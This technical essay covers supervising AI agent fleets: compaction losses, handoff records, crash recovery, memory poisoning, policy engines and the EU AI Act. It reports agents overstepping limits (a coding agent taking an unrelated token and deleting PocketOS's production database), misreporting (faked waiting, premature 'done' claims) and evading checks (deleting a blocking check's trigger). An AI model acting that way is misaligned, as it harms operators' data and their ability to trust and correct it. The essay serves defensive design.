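Suppose each summary keeps a given fact with probability 0.98. The fact then survives 20 successive summaries with probability 0.98^20, or about 0.67. A task with 30 such facts would lose about ten of them, even though each summary usually drops one or none.

The losses compound because each summary starts from the one before. Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor all work this way, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). The model also has to write the summary before anyone knows the next question, so it can only guess which details will matter.

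Two studies measured how many rules were lost in summaries. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarise the settings of 20 real agents with Claude Code's own prompt, and counted the safety rules that remained. Salle and colleagues counted how many of a programming task's three rules against cheating remained in each summary.

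| | 1 summary | 5 summaries | 10 summaries | 20 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, 0.98 per summary | 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| Safety rules (Zerhoudi and colleagues) | 53% | 10% | – | – |
| Rules against cheating (Salle and colleagues) | about 67% | – | about 33% | – |

The first summary lost far more than the illustration assumes, but the losses then slowed. If every summary had kept 53% of the safety rules, only 4% would have remained after five summaries. Perhaps a model drops the most easily lost items in the first summary, and the rest stand out more in the shorter text.

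Exact values and exceptions tend to be lost first, according to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026). For example, "Leave the shared rounding function alone, because the tax reports depend on it" might become "be careful with rounding". Salle and colleagues found that in real coding sessions, instructions about how to work and what to avoid disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

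Most of this did not show up in test scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of a million tokens, did about equally well whether the harness summarised at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 at the lowest setting on one benchmark and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. Salle and colleagues argue that summaries do less harm on benchmarks because the goal never changes and the agent can reread its progress in files. An operator's remark halfway through a session may exist only in the conversation, so a high benchmark score is weak evidence that an agent will still follow that remark an hour later.

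### Rereading the original

If the agent rereads a stored original after every summary, its chance of having the fact is still 98% on the twentieth reading, because an error in one reading does not carry over into the next.

Anthropic stores each session of its hosted agents as a log outside the context window. The harness can fetch any part of the log, such as the events just before a particular action. Irrational Exuberance, an engineering blog, describes a simpler version in which the agent can open its previous context as a file. A team that already keeps full traces has most of the text it needs to do this.

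Simply storing the text may not help, however. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and told the agent where it was, no model's scores clearly improved. The two models with large context windows had lost little before this change. GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 on the benchmark where it had struggled, though that comparison rests on about six runs each. An agent also has to suspect that something is missing before it looks in the file, and *Beyond Compaction* (2026) lists as one limit of summaries that their errors are not visible in the summary itself.

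Having the harness put the few things that must not change back into the context window is safer than waiting for the agent to ask for them. Adding a 500-token text to each of 1,000 model calls uses another half a million tokens, which costs 50 cents at $1 per million. Zerhoudi and colleagues use a classifier to pick out the lines that must be kept word for word. A program with fixed rules then shortens the rest or replaces it with placeholders. With this method, 96% of safety rules remained after five rounds, but an important rule still needs enforcement outside the model.

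### What a handoff record contains

A handoff record is a short document written for the next agent or person. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, is an early account of such records. According to VentureBeat, two failures led to it. Some agents tried to do too much at once and ran out of context partway through, so the next agent had to guess what had happened. Others started late in a project, saw that much of the work existed, and declared the job done.

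ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* describes Anthropic's solution. One agent set up a list of features, a code repository and a progress file. Later agents worked on one feature at a time and updated the files before they stopped. The feature list helps keep agents from finishing too early, because they can check the code against it to see what the project still needs.

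In March 2026, Anthropic compared such a handoff with compaction. A context reset clears the window and starts a fresh agent from the handoff record, while compaction lets the same agent continue on a shortened history. A reset gives the agent a clean start but takes time and tokens, and it fails if the record omits something important. Anthropic dropped the resets and relied on automatic compaction because Claude Opus 4.5 mostly lacked Sonnet 4.5's tendency to end tasks early. Even with better models, the record is still needed because a crash or a change of operator can interrupt the work.

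The record below continues the invented refund case. An agent has started work on partial refunds, where a customer returns only some of the items.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Partial refunds on voucher orders must add up to exactly what the customer paid. |
| Limits | Do not change the shared rounding function. Do not use the live payment database. |
| Decisions and reasons | Refund the amount paid so far, less the discounted price of the items kept. Refunding item by item would pay back €9.00 on an order of €8.99. Rounding each item down would pay back only €8.97. |
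| Finished | Orders with one voucher. |
| Open | Orders with two vouchers. Do we refund postage? Asked the operator at 14:10, no answer yet. |
| Evidence | Test run 812 on the test server; trace t31. |
| Next step | Write a failing test for an order with two vouchers before changing any code. |

A person can read this in under a minute. Reading the conversation behind it would take ten hours if it ran to 200,000 tokens, assuming 0.75 words per token and 250 words a minute.

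The record needs the reasons as well as the decisions, because otherwise the next agent might see that rounding each item down is simpler and try it again. The next agent can use the evidence to check that the finished part works instead of trusting the record. The supervisory layer can fill in the evidence line from the test server. The agent should update the record after every completed step, because it can't write one at the end if it crashes.

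*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveys 29 prompts that agent systems use for compaction, most of which call for decisions and next steps. A model that has to fill in a heading may write something that never happened, so the paper also tests a step that deletes entries with no support in the history. This step made results more consistent across repeated runs on two benchmarks, with each of two models.

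Slack uses a record of this kind for a team of agents that investigate security alerts. A "Director" agent decides what to ask, "Expert" agents gather evidence and a "Critic" checks their findings. The Director keeps a journal with six types of entry: decisions, observations, findings, questions, actions and hypotheses. In one investigation, it noted at 09:33 that a suspicious command had run during a software installation. At 09:40 it recorded that all four experts considered the alert false, and decided to conclude the investigation. Every agent receives the journal but no message history. New entries are added without rewriting old ones, so agents in later rounds can read a first-round decision as it was written rather than through a series of summaries.

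### Resuming after a crash

A handoff record doesn't have enough detail to resume a run that stops in the middle of a step. To do that, the layer needs a log of every completed step, stored outside any process that might crash. In an early version of Anthropic's hosted agents, the log was in the same container (an isolated environment on a server) as the harness and the agent's files, so a container failure destroyed the session. Anthropic then moved the log out of the container. After a crash, a new harness fetches the log and continues from the last event.

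To continue, the harness replays the log. It gives the model the recorded results of completed steps and does not run the tools again. This gets difficult when a step has started but the log contains no result. Suppose an agent refunds €3.00:

1. The harness logs that it is about to send the refund.
2. It sends the request to the payment service.
3. The service pays the customer.
4. The harness logs the confirmation.

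A crash between steps 3 and 4 leaves the same log as a crash between steps 1 and 2. The customer may therefore receive €6.00 if the new harness resends the request, or nothing if it doesn't. In a fleet that makes 2,000 payments a day and loses one confirmation in 1,000, automatic retries would double-pay two customers a day.

Payment services usually solve this with a unique key. The harness creates the key before it sends anything, saves it in step 1 and attaches it to the request. If the service has already handled a request with that key, it returns the first result and does not pay again.

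Agents make these keys harder to use. An ordinary program repeats a request exactly, so it can calculate the key from the request's content. A model may word the retry differently, and Wang, Wen and colleagues warn that the key may then no longer match. For example, "Refund for returned mug" and "mug returned, refund due" would count as two payments. The harness should tie the key to the event that must happen only once, such as the second return on order 5121. If a retry has the same key but a different amount, the service should refuse it and a person should review the case.

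Wang, Wen and colleagues also cite research showing that an agent restored to an earlier checkpoint can repeat payments it has already made. Restoring the checkpoint rewinds the agent's state but not the bank's, so the harness must not rewind the list of used keys. Some services, including many email systems, don't accept keys, so the harness can search the sent messages before it tries again, and ask a person if it still can't tell whether the action went through.

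A crashed run can also look like a finished one. Wang, Wen and colleagues scanned 58 runs of one system. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter caused an error that ended the run, and in 25 of those 26, the harness printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. The layer should therefore record how each run ended, separately from its output.

### Where errors enter and how they persist

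Even a perfect restart restores the agent's mistakes along with its progress. In their study of 95 failed runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues also traced each error through its run. The runs came from two public collections and six multi-agent systems. For each run, a separate instance of Claude read the full record and filled in a 38-field form. It looked for the earliest fault that contributed to the failure, the steps where agents reused the faulty information, and the point where the failure became visible.

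The median fault appeared only 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was about two thirds of the run. In 71 of the 95 runs, the fault first affected a plan, a list of facts or something else the agents were working from. Of the faults, 42% were wrong decisions made despite adequate information, 26% were invented facts or results, and 11% were misread or dropped observations.

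Agents then kept reusing the faulty information in 74 runs. Something flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically replanned their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so they returned to the same loop.

The paper opens with an example from a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A handoff record from that run would have wrongly listed "asked Alex Turner" as finished.

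Restoring the agents to the point just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so a restored agent would probably have repeated it. An operator should therefore change something before restarting a failed run, for instance by deleting a false belief from the record and adding the evidence against it.

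One weakness of the study is that no person checked a sample of Claude's forms, although people had earlier labelled the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. Claude's starting point was within one step of theirs in 52 of these. Counting differences of any size, it was earlier in 37 and later in 11. Some disagreement is natural, because Claude and the people were labelling slightly different things. Another weakness is that the agents worked in sandboxes, where none of the errors did damage outside them. Restoring the agent's own state would presumably be enough in fewer cases with agents that send payments or emails.

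### When stored memory is wrong

A false belief saved in a memory that many runs share can mislead all of them, whereas one held only within a run disappears when that run ends. An agent whose tests time out once might note that the test server is unreliable, and later agents might skip the tests. A correct note can also go out of date, as the warning about the rounding function would if someone repaired the tax reports. If 2% of entries become outdated each month and nobody removes any, more than a fifth are wrong after a year.

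Attackers can plant entries too. Suppose a customer's email contains the sentence "refunds under €50 need no receipt", and an agent saves it as shop policy. The next agent sees only a note in its own organisation's memory, not the email it came from. *Claude Managed Agents*, a third-party guide, warns that memory stores allow both reading and writing by default, so hostile text can reach later sessions. It recommends read-only access wherever an agent doesn't need to change the store. That protects reference material but not the notes that agents have to write themselves.

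Every entry in those notes should at least name its source, so that a later agent can treat a customer's email as a claim and the operator's instruction as a rule. In the trajectory study, labelling the source of stored facts was the most direct remedy for 20 of the 95 failures, more than any other control. Most of these failures involved invented facts, which a ban on storing claims without a source would have prevented agents from storing.

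A source may still not support the claim it is cited for. Slack's Critic gives each finding a credibility score, and only credible events enter the shared timeline. Of 170,000 findings, about 26% scored below "plausible", including 15% where the Critic found no evidence or found that the evidence had been misread. The Critic is a language model, so its scores are not a measured error rate, but they suggest that a team that stores every finding unchecked will store many bad ones.

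Notes about things that change, such as prices or who is on call, should also have an expiry date. After that date, the agent has to recheck the fact before using it. The operator's decisions can stay in the notes until somebody revokes them.

Review is harder to scale. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (May 2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that searches past sessions and stored memories for patterns, such as recurring mistakes, and revises the memories. The changes can take effect automatically or wait for a person's approval. Automatic revision saves time, but it could turn one planted note into a general lesson. Operators who cannot read every change could review only those that affect money, permissions or many agents, and let the rest take effect automatically.

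Deleting a bad entry may not be enough. If 40 runs read it and five of them wrote new notes based on it, those five runs also need attention. The team can find them only if its traces record which memories each run read and wrote.

### How a supervising model keeps its own context small

Some teams have a model direct their agents and answer routine questions. If that model receives every agent's full history, it may confuse one agent's problem with another's. *Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping* (Patel, 2026) proposes a method, DACS, to prevent this. Most of the time, the supervising model receives only one status entry of at most 200 tokens for each agent. The entry gives the agent's name, task, state, latest output and urgency.

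When an agent asks for a decision, the software loads that agent's full context (its task, its earlier exchanges with the supervisor and its current output). The other agents remain as status entries. After answering, the supervising model returns to the short list of status entries. Further requests wait in a queue, but an urgent one can interrupt. Ordinary software assembles the text and counts the tokens, so the supervising model does not have to decide what to leave out.

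Patel compared DACS with a version that loaded every agent's full context for every decision. In 160 of the 200 trials, scripted agents asked prepared questions, and a program checked the answers for expected keywords. In the other 40, agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 asked their own questions, and language models judged the answers. The table shows the share of correct answers, with the average size of the supervisor's context in brackets.

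| Agents | DACS | Everything loaded |
|---|---|---|
| 3, scripted | 96.7% (561 tokens) | 60.0% (1,191 tokens) |
| 5, scripted | 96.7% (633 tokens) | 38.7% (1,720 tokens) |
| 10, scripted | 90.0% (816 tokens) | 21.0% (2,883 tokens) |
| 3, real | 79.8% (654 tokens) | 62.6% (1,361 tokens) |
| 5, real | 83.7% (799 tokens) | 63.3% (2,275 tokens) |

In the scripted trials with three agents and everything loaded into the context window, 57% of answers contained keywords from another agent's question, compared with 3% under DACS. A bigger window would not have fixed this, because the window was never close to full. Even 2,883 tokens took up less than 2% of the model's 204,800-token limit.

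DACS also did better when the agents depended on each other's work, a case Patel designed to favour loading everything. With DACS, 94.0% of answers were correct, compared with 56.7% when everything was loaded.

The results with real agents are less dramatic but probably a better guide. DACS still led by 17 to 20 percentage points, but the version with everything loaded did no worse with five agents than with three, so the collapse in the scripted trials did not recur. It is hard to say why, because the two sets of trials used different supervising models as well as different agents. Patel, an independent researcher, tested at most ten agents, and at most five real ones. Loading everything is also an easy method to beat. The experiment did not include a supervisor that sees only the agent asking the question, so it does not show whether the status entries help.

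At the full 200 tokens per entry, 100 agents need 20,000 tokens, which fits easily in a context window of a million tokens. The 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform would need six million, so a fleet of that size would need several supervising models, each responsible for a group of agents.

Agents write the short status entries themselves and may overstate their success here too. A supervising model that studies one agent at a time would also probably miss the customer table that three agents together exposed, because each agent's entry would look harmless.

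## Enforcing rules while agents are working

The handoff record in the refund case contains the line "Do not use the live payment database." An agent will usually obey it, but a later summary may drop the line, a planted instruction may contradict it, or the agent may decide that its task justifies an exception. If the agent has no password for the database, its query fails in all of these cases.

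*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) distinguishes instructions from enforced limits by their effect on an agent's path, the sequence of steps it takes in a run. An instruction makes harmful paths less likely, while an enforced limit removes them. By this standard, checks inside the agent's code don't count as enforcement, since an agent that can write code may be able to get around them. A policy engine that the agent calls voluntarily doesn't count either, because the agent can skip the call.

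### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. In April 2026, a coding agent (Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6) was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. When it found a mismatched credential, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a database storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host.

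Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It searched for a token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete storage. The agent sent Railway a single request, and nine seconds later the production database, which customers were using, was gone, along with the backups on the same volume. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April.

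The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote what he calls a confession, listing the rules it had broken. Like an agent's closing summary, this is weak evidence. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* reports that one of the rules the agent quoted banned destructive commands in git, a version control program, unless the user explicitly requested them. The agent deleted the volume with a web request, not a git command. A careful engineer would see that the same principle applied, but a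 rule in a prompt works only if the agent sees this too. Crane concludes that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing".

Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted, but Railway's Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that they could be limited to a single workspace, project or environment. Abdelwahab adds that the process of creating a token did not make this choice obvious. These limits restrict where a token works, but Abdelwahab does not say that they restrict what it can do there. A company's domains usually point to its production system, so a token for that environment might still have been able to delete the production database.

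The table lists limits that could have applied, and some that would not have helped.

| Limit | Effect on this deletion |
|---|---|
| A token that can only change domains | Railway refuses the request |
| A token that expires after an hour | Railway refuses the request, unless someone had just created the token |
| Tokens stored where agents cannot read them | The agent finds nothing to use |
| Network access to approved addresses only | The request never leaves the agent's machine, if Railway is not on the list |
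| A policy engine that checks every command and request | The engine blocks the request or holds it for a person |
| A policy engine that checks only a list of named tools | None, since the agent wrote its own web request |
| Delayed deletion | The database goes offline, but PocketOS can restore it |
| A backup elsewhere, under a different credential | PocketOS loses only the data since that backup |
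| A spending limit | None, since deleting a volume costs nothing |
| A stop button | None, since nobody could react within nine seconds |

Railway already let people undo deletions for 48 hours, but only those made on its dashboard. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, and an employee confirms that the 48 hours did not apply to requests sent by software. PocketOS had the same problem eleven days later. On 1 May, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that the 48 hours now apply to those requests too.

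Railway's documentation also describes a command that deletes files from a volume but won't run when an AI agent invokes it. This limit is enforced outside the prompt, but it covers only that one command. The agent in April bypassed Railway's command-line program.

### Registers, identities and credentials

An organisation can't limit an agent it doesn't know about. Kaptein and colleagues propose a register in which each agent has an entry stating its purpose, risk class, owner and tools. The entry also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the agent's definition that changes if anyone edits the definition. When a task starts, the policy engine recalculates the hash and blocks the agent if the result doesn't match the registered hash. An agent therefore can't gain a new tool without a new registration.

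The hash covers only the definition, so it stays the same if a model provider updates a model without changing its name or if a false note enters the agent's memory. The owner's name can also go out of date when people change jobs, so it makes sense for the engine to refuse agents whose owner has left.

Each agent also needs its own identity. If 40 agents share one credential and one misbehaves, an operator may hesitate to revoke the credential because doing so stops all 40. An agent that uses an employee's login inherits every access right the employee has collected over the years.

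A good credential limits which systems an agent can reach, what it can do there and for how long. Suppose an agent needs a database for 20 minutes a week. A permanent token works all week, about 500 times as long as necessary, and anyone who finds it can use it at any time. The layer can remove most of this exposure by issuing a token for each task that expires when the task ends. The agent itself can still misuse the token during the task.

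It is safer still for a separate program to hold the credential and attach it to requests that the rules allow, so that the agent never has it. Railway's connection service for agents does part of this. Users sign in through a browser and choose which projects the agent may access, and the service issues short-lived tokens that it doesn't leave on the user's disk. Its fixed set of tools also limits what an agent can do, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab overstates the protection in saying that the tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

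Spending limits protect against a different fault, such as an agent that rents servers in a loop. They need to block purchases rather than just send alerts, because an agent can spend a lot before anyone reads an alert. They also need to reserve money before an agent spends it. Suppose a fleet has €100 left for the day and ten agents check the balance at the same moment. Each sees €100 and spends €80, so the fleet spends €800. If the software reserves each €80 before allowing the purchase, the first agent gets its money and the other nine have to wait. A maximum number of steps per run similarly stops agents that repeat themselves without buying anything.

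### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Credentials determine which actions an agent can take, but some actions that are harmless separately cause harm when combined. Suppose the online shop has a support agent that may read customer records, because it answers questions about orders, and may send external email, because it writes to suppliers. The shop wants to prevent the agent from sending external email after it reads customer records, since the email might contain customer data.

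| Run so far | Proposed step | What the shop wants |
|---|---|---|
| Read the product list | Send an external email | Allow |
| Sent an external email | Read a customer record | Allow |
| Read a customer record | Send an external email | Block |

A permission list can't express this because it has only one setting for each combination of agent and action type, and the first and third rows both involve the support agent sending external email. If the list allows these emails, customer data can leak, but if it forbids them, the agent can't write to suppliers. The shop could use software that withdraws the email permission as soon as the agent reads a record, but that software would be tracking the path, which a plain list doesn't do.

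Kaptein and colleagues write a rule that can take the path into account as a function:

π_j(A, P_i, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| j | Which rule this is | No external email after reading customer records |
| A | The agent, with its entry in the register | The support agent |
| P_i | The path so far: the first i steps, each with its type, input and result | Step 1 read the record of a customer |
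| s\* | The proposed next step, with its type and input but no result, since it has not happened yet | Send this text to this address |
| Σ | Facts that the policy engine keeps for the whole fleet | Which agents have received customer data |

The function returns the probability that the proposed step would break rule j. For the shop's rule, it returns 1 if the step is an external email and the agent has already read a customer record, and 0 otherwise.

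An ordinary permission list is a special case of this function that depends only on A and the type of s\*. An instruction in a prompt doesn't evaluate anything, so it isn't a case of this function.

For this rule, the engine can keep a single marker for each run and set it when the agent first reads a customer record, instead of rereading the whole path at every step. Kaptein and colleagues say that a few such facts are enough for all of their example rules. They also require the function to be deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same result. An auditor can then reproduce a decision months later, which is harder when a language model does the screening.

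The shared state Σ matters when agents work together. If the shop tried to avoid path rules by having one agent read records and another send email, the first agent could still pass a customer's address to the second in a message, and the second agent's own path would not show that a customer file had been read. The engine can catch this only if the marker is attached to the message. The marker should also be attached to handoff records. Otherwise an agent could read customer data, write some of it into its handoff record and stop, and the next run would start with the data but without the restriction.

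Kaptein and colleagues consider it an open problem exactly what should pass from a subagent to the agent that started it. They suggest passing on at least the highest sensitivity level of any data the subagent read. This is cautious, but it will restrict some agents that received only a harmless answer.

### A budget for violations

Some rules return a value between 0 and 1. In one of the paper's examples, each data source has a sensitivity level. If the highest level is 4 and an agent has read data at level 2, an external email scores 2/4, or 0.5. Another rule's score rises with the length of the run, so at step 20 of a permitted 100, it returns 0.2.

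The engine combines the scores for a proposed step with this formula:

v_i = 1 − (1 − π_1) × (1 − π_2) × …

Here, the combined score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. If the scores were true probabilities and the rules were independent, this would be the chance that the step breaks at least one of them. But if two rules both respond to the same fact, such as an earlier read of customer data, the formula counts it twice. Many low scores can also produce a high combined score. If 20 rules each return 0.05, the combined score is 0.64, so the engine might block a step that every rule scored as low risk.

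Across the whole fleet, Kaptein and colleagues want the engine to let agents complete as much useful work as possible while the expected number of violations stays within a budget, B. The engine estimates this number by adding up each task's score at its final step. If B is 0.1 and 200 tasks are under way, their average final score must not exceed 0.0005. The aim includes useful work because an engine could otherwise avoid all violations by blocking everything.

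One weakness of the budget is that its scores are not yet true probabilities, so a budget of 0.1 does not reliably mean 0.1 violations. A run at step 20 of 100 does not have a 20% chance of violating anything, and sensitivity levels are set by somebody's judgement. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this and say that fixing it would require many past runs in which people had marked the real violations.

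Counting only the final step is also a problem because it ignores risk from earlier steps. Suppose the engine blocks scores above 0.8, and an agent sends an email that scores 0.5, saves a note and finishes. The sensitivity rule returns 0 for saving a note, so the email adds nothing to the total. An organisation using such a budget should probably count the highest score among the steps each run carried out.

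Kaptein and colleagues expect the large majority of rules that organisations need to be simpler, returning only 0 or 1, like the shop's email rule. An organisation can enforce these today without setting a budget or estimating probabilities.

### False blocks, delay and who writes the rules

The shop's rule would block a lot of good work, because a support agent often has to read a customer's record to answer that customer. Suppose an agent reads a record and then proposes an email in 200 runs a day. In 198 of them it is replying to the customer, and in two it would leak data. The rule blocks all 200, so 99% of the blocks are mistakes.

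The shop can refine the rule to allow an email if the agent has read only one customer's record and is writing to the address in that record. If 180 of the replies meet this condition, the rule blocks 20 emails a day, including both leaks if they were going to other addresses. The refined rule needs the full function because it uses more of the path and more of the proposed step.

When the engine blocks an action, it doesn't have to end the run. It can also pause the run, give the agent a hint or ask a person. The hint matters because a blocked agent may look for a way around the obstacle. At PocketOS, the agent started searching for a token after a credential didn't work. A refusal should therefore include a permitted alternative, such as "ask the operator for access", and the enforcement layer should closely monitor what the agent does next.

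Delay is probably a smaller problem. Kaptein and colleagues expect that checking up to a few hundred rules takes little time compared with a model call, though they have not measured it. If each check takes 10 milliseconds, checking all ten tool calls in the 97-second session in OpenAI's tracing documentation would add a tenth of a second.

An outage of the rule engine does more harm, because the organisation must then either stop its agents or let them work without enforcement. An engine that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. Kaptein and colleagues consider stopping the agents the only acceptable default where regulation requires guarantees. Elsewhere, it may be reasonable to let agents keep working on separate copies of code and hold back anything that would leave the organisation until the engine is running again.

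Kaptein and colleagues suggest a library of rule templates. A compliance officer could write a rule without programming by choosing a template such as "no external action after reading data above level X" and filling in the level. But someone who knows the systems still has to label the data. If an engineer adds a table of customer addresses and nobody labels it, the rule won't apply to it.

Rules can also cause trouble when they are applied exactly as worded. One of the paper's rules blocks external actions by high-risk agents unless the path contains a human approval. As written, a single approval early in a run would permit every later email. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new rule in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, and checking the results before enforcing it. Such a trial is important because a rule change affects the entire fleet at once. In the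 shop, a day in this mode would have revealed the 198 blocked replies.

The engine also can't check actions that don't pass through it. If an agent writes a script that reads the customer table and sends an email, the engine may treat the script as one step called "run code". The script should therefore run in an isolated environment where the engine checks the database query and the email separately. Kaptein and colleagues also assume that current agents do not plan ways around the engine, and call this assumption fragile. In Zhang's transcripts, an agent deleted the trigger for a check that had blocked it, so the assumption already seems to fail sometimes.

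The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan work for Kyvvu, a company that makes such an engine. The claims about speed and ease of use depend on evidence from the product, but the argument that permission lists can't express path rules doesn't.

### Stopping and undoing

Before ending an agent's program, an operator should set the policy engine to refuse the agent's requests and should revoke its credentials. The agent may have started scripts or subagents that keep running after the main program stops, but they can do much less without credentials. The same order works for a group of agents or the whole fleet if the register shows which agents belong together.

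Stopping an agent is not always safe. If the operator stops it after it has sent a refund but before the log contains the confirmation, the log won't show whether the refund went through, just as after a crash. Unless the danger is immediate, the layer should let the current step finish, then stop the agent before the next one.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that stop switches and rollback may both fail for agents. A switch that shuts down a system when a certain event occurs works only if somebody foresaw the event, and agents often operate in situations nobody foresaw. Rollback requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action.

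The first point applies to automatic switches. A person can press a button without having listed the possible reasons in advance, but has to notice the problem in time, which was impossible at PocketOS. The second point depends partly on design. Railway's customers could not reverse the deletion of a volume in April but could in May, although agents and databases worked the same way in both months. Abdelwahab advises making destructive actions slow and recovery fast.

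| Action | How to undo it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Change to code | Restore the earlier version | Anything the changed code did while it ran |
| Deleted database | Restore it within the waiting period or from a separate backup | The outage, and data entered since the backup |
| Refund | Ask the customer to return the money | The customer may refuse |
| Email | Send a correction | The recipient has read it |

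A waiting period before a deletion becomes permanent helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a volume on a Friday afternoon, a 48-hour waiting period ends before the office opens on Monday. The enforcement layer should therefore notify the owner of every scheduled deletion, and the agent that scheduled it must not be able to shorten the wait.

### What the EU AI Act requires

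The EU AI Act imposes duties on record-keeping, human oversight and use that resemble parts of a supervisory layer. They apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that serve as safety components of certain products or are used for purposes the Act lists, including determining access to education and assessing creditworthiness. An agent that assesses loan applicants for a bank would probably qualify, while one that repairs refund code probably would not. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a high-risk system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. In the loan example, the bank is the deployer.

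| Article | Who must act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, monitor it, override its output and stop it in a safe state |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions for use, assign competent overseers, monitor the system, keep its logs and respond to risks |

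Under Article 12, the logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and allow the deployer to monitor operation (European Commission, *Article 12*; Mishcon de Reya, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*). Traces that leave out subagents would make all of this difficult.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the deployer's duties in more detail. Overseers must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The deployer must report serious incidents immediately. Employers must inform workers before using such a system at the workplace, and deployers must tell people when a listed system makes or assists decisions about them.

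Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. At 10,000 turns a day, the example fleet's spans would take up only about 44 GB over that time. Handling the full text is harder, because a team that deletes it after a few weeks for privacy reasons would need to check whether it counts as part of the system's logs.

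These duties do not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 (SCL, *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, 2026). The Council of the EU's *Timeline* now lists 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 14 suits agents. It assumes that people can follow the system's behaviour as it happens and halt or reverse its actions. A provider also needs to know a lot about the underlying model to help overseers interpret it, and the Act does not require the model's developer to disclose enough. These objections are stronger for a fleet that works faster than anyone can read than for a single agent with delayed actions and few permissions.

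They also see a gap between the two roles. Providers must design oversight measures and may leave deployers to carry them out, but in their reading Article 26 does not clearly oblige deployers to do so. The text also allows a stricter reading, because deployers must follow the instructions for use. The article also mentions deployers' freedom to organise resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which seems to assume that deployers will implement those measures. Until courts or regulators settle the matter, a provider can reduce the doubt by including the measures in its instructions.

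### Making an organisation answer for an action

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) separates oversight from governance: "Oversight can stop an action; governance makes an organization answer for it." Even if people could always stop an agent in time, someone would still have to decide who compensates a rental company for a lost Saturday's business. An organisation answers for an action when somebody can question it, judge it and require a correction. A log can serve as evidence in that process but can't replace it.

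Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public sources on agents, 46 of them research papers, and noted which functions each described clearly.

| Function | Sources that describe it clearly |
|---|---|
| Access to tools | 40 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 |
| A check before a consequential action | 6 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 |
| Recovery | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

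The one source on challenging an action discussed AI design in general and did not describe a working agent. The counts don't show how often real systems lack these functions, since companies may have controls they don't publish and many research papers are about something else. One person did most of the classification, and Shi and DiFranzo report no independent check of it. Still, a few disputed labels could not explain the gap between 37 and 1.

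Several parties contributed to the loss at PocketOS. The agent chose the deletion, Cursor's safeguards didn't prevent it, Railway carried it out without a delay, and PocketOS stored the token where the agent could read it. Abdelwahab notes that the request was authenticated. This explains why Railway's software accepted it, but doesn't show whether anyone had authorised it. Crane complained to Railway's managers publicly on X. The people waiting for rental cars had no contract with Railway or Cursor and probably didn't know that an agent was involved. The agent's confession didn't help them, since an agent can't pay compensation or change Railway's policy.

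Listing an owner for each agent in a register is a start, but a name alone is little evidence that anyone supervises the agent. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often present an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It asks for a named reviewer, the decisions that person is authorised to make, the events that trigger intervention, an escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

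People outside the organisation need to know only that an agent acted, which organisation is responsible, and how to ask for a correction. They shouldn't need the full trace, which may contain other people's data. In the refund case, the shop could print a reference number on every refund notice and store the same number in the trace. A customer who received a cent too little could quote the number, and the shop could then find the agent, the rule and the operator who approved the change, and pay the missing cent.

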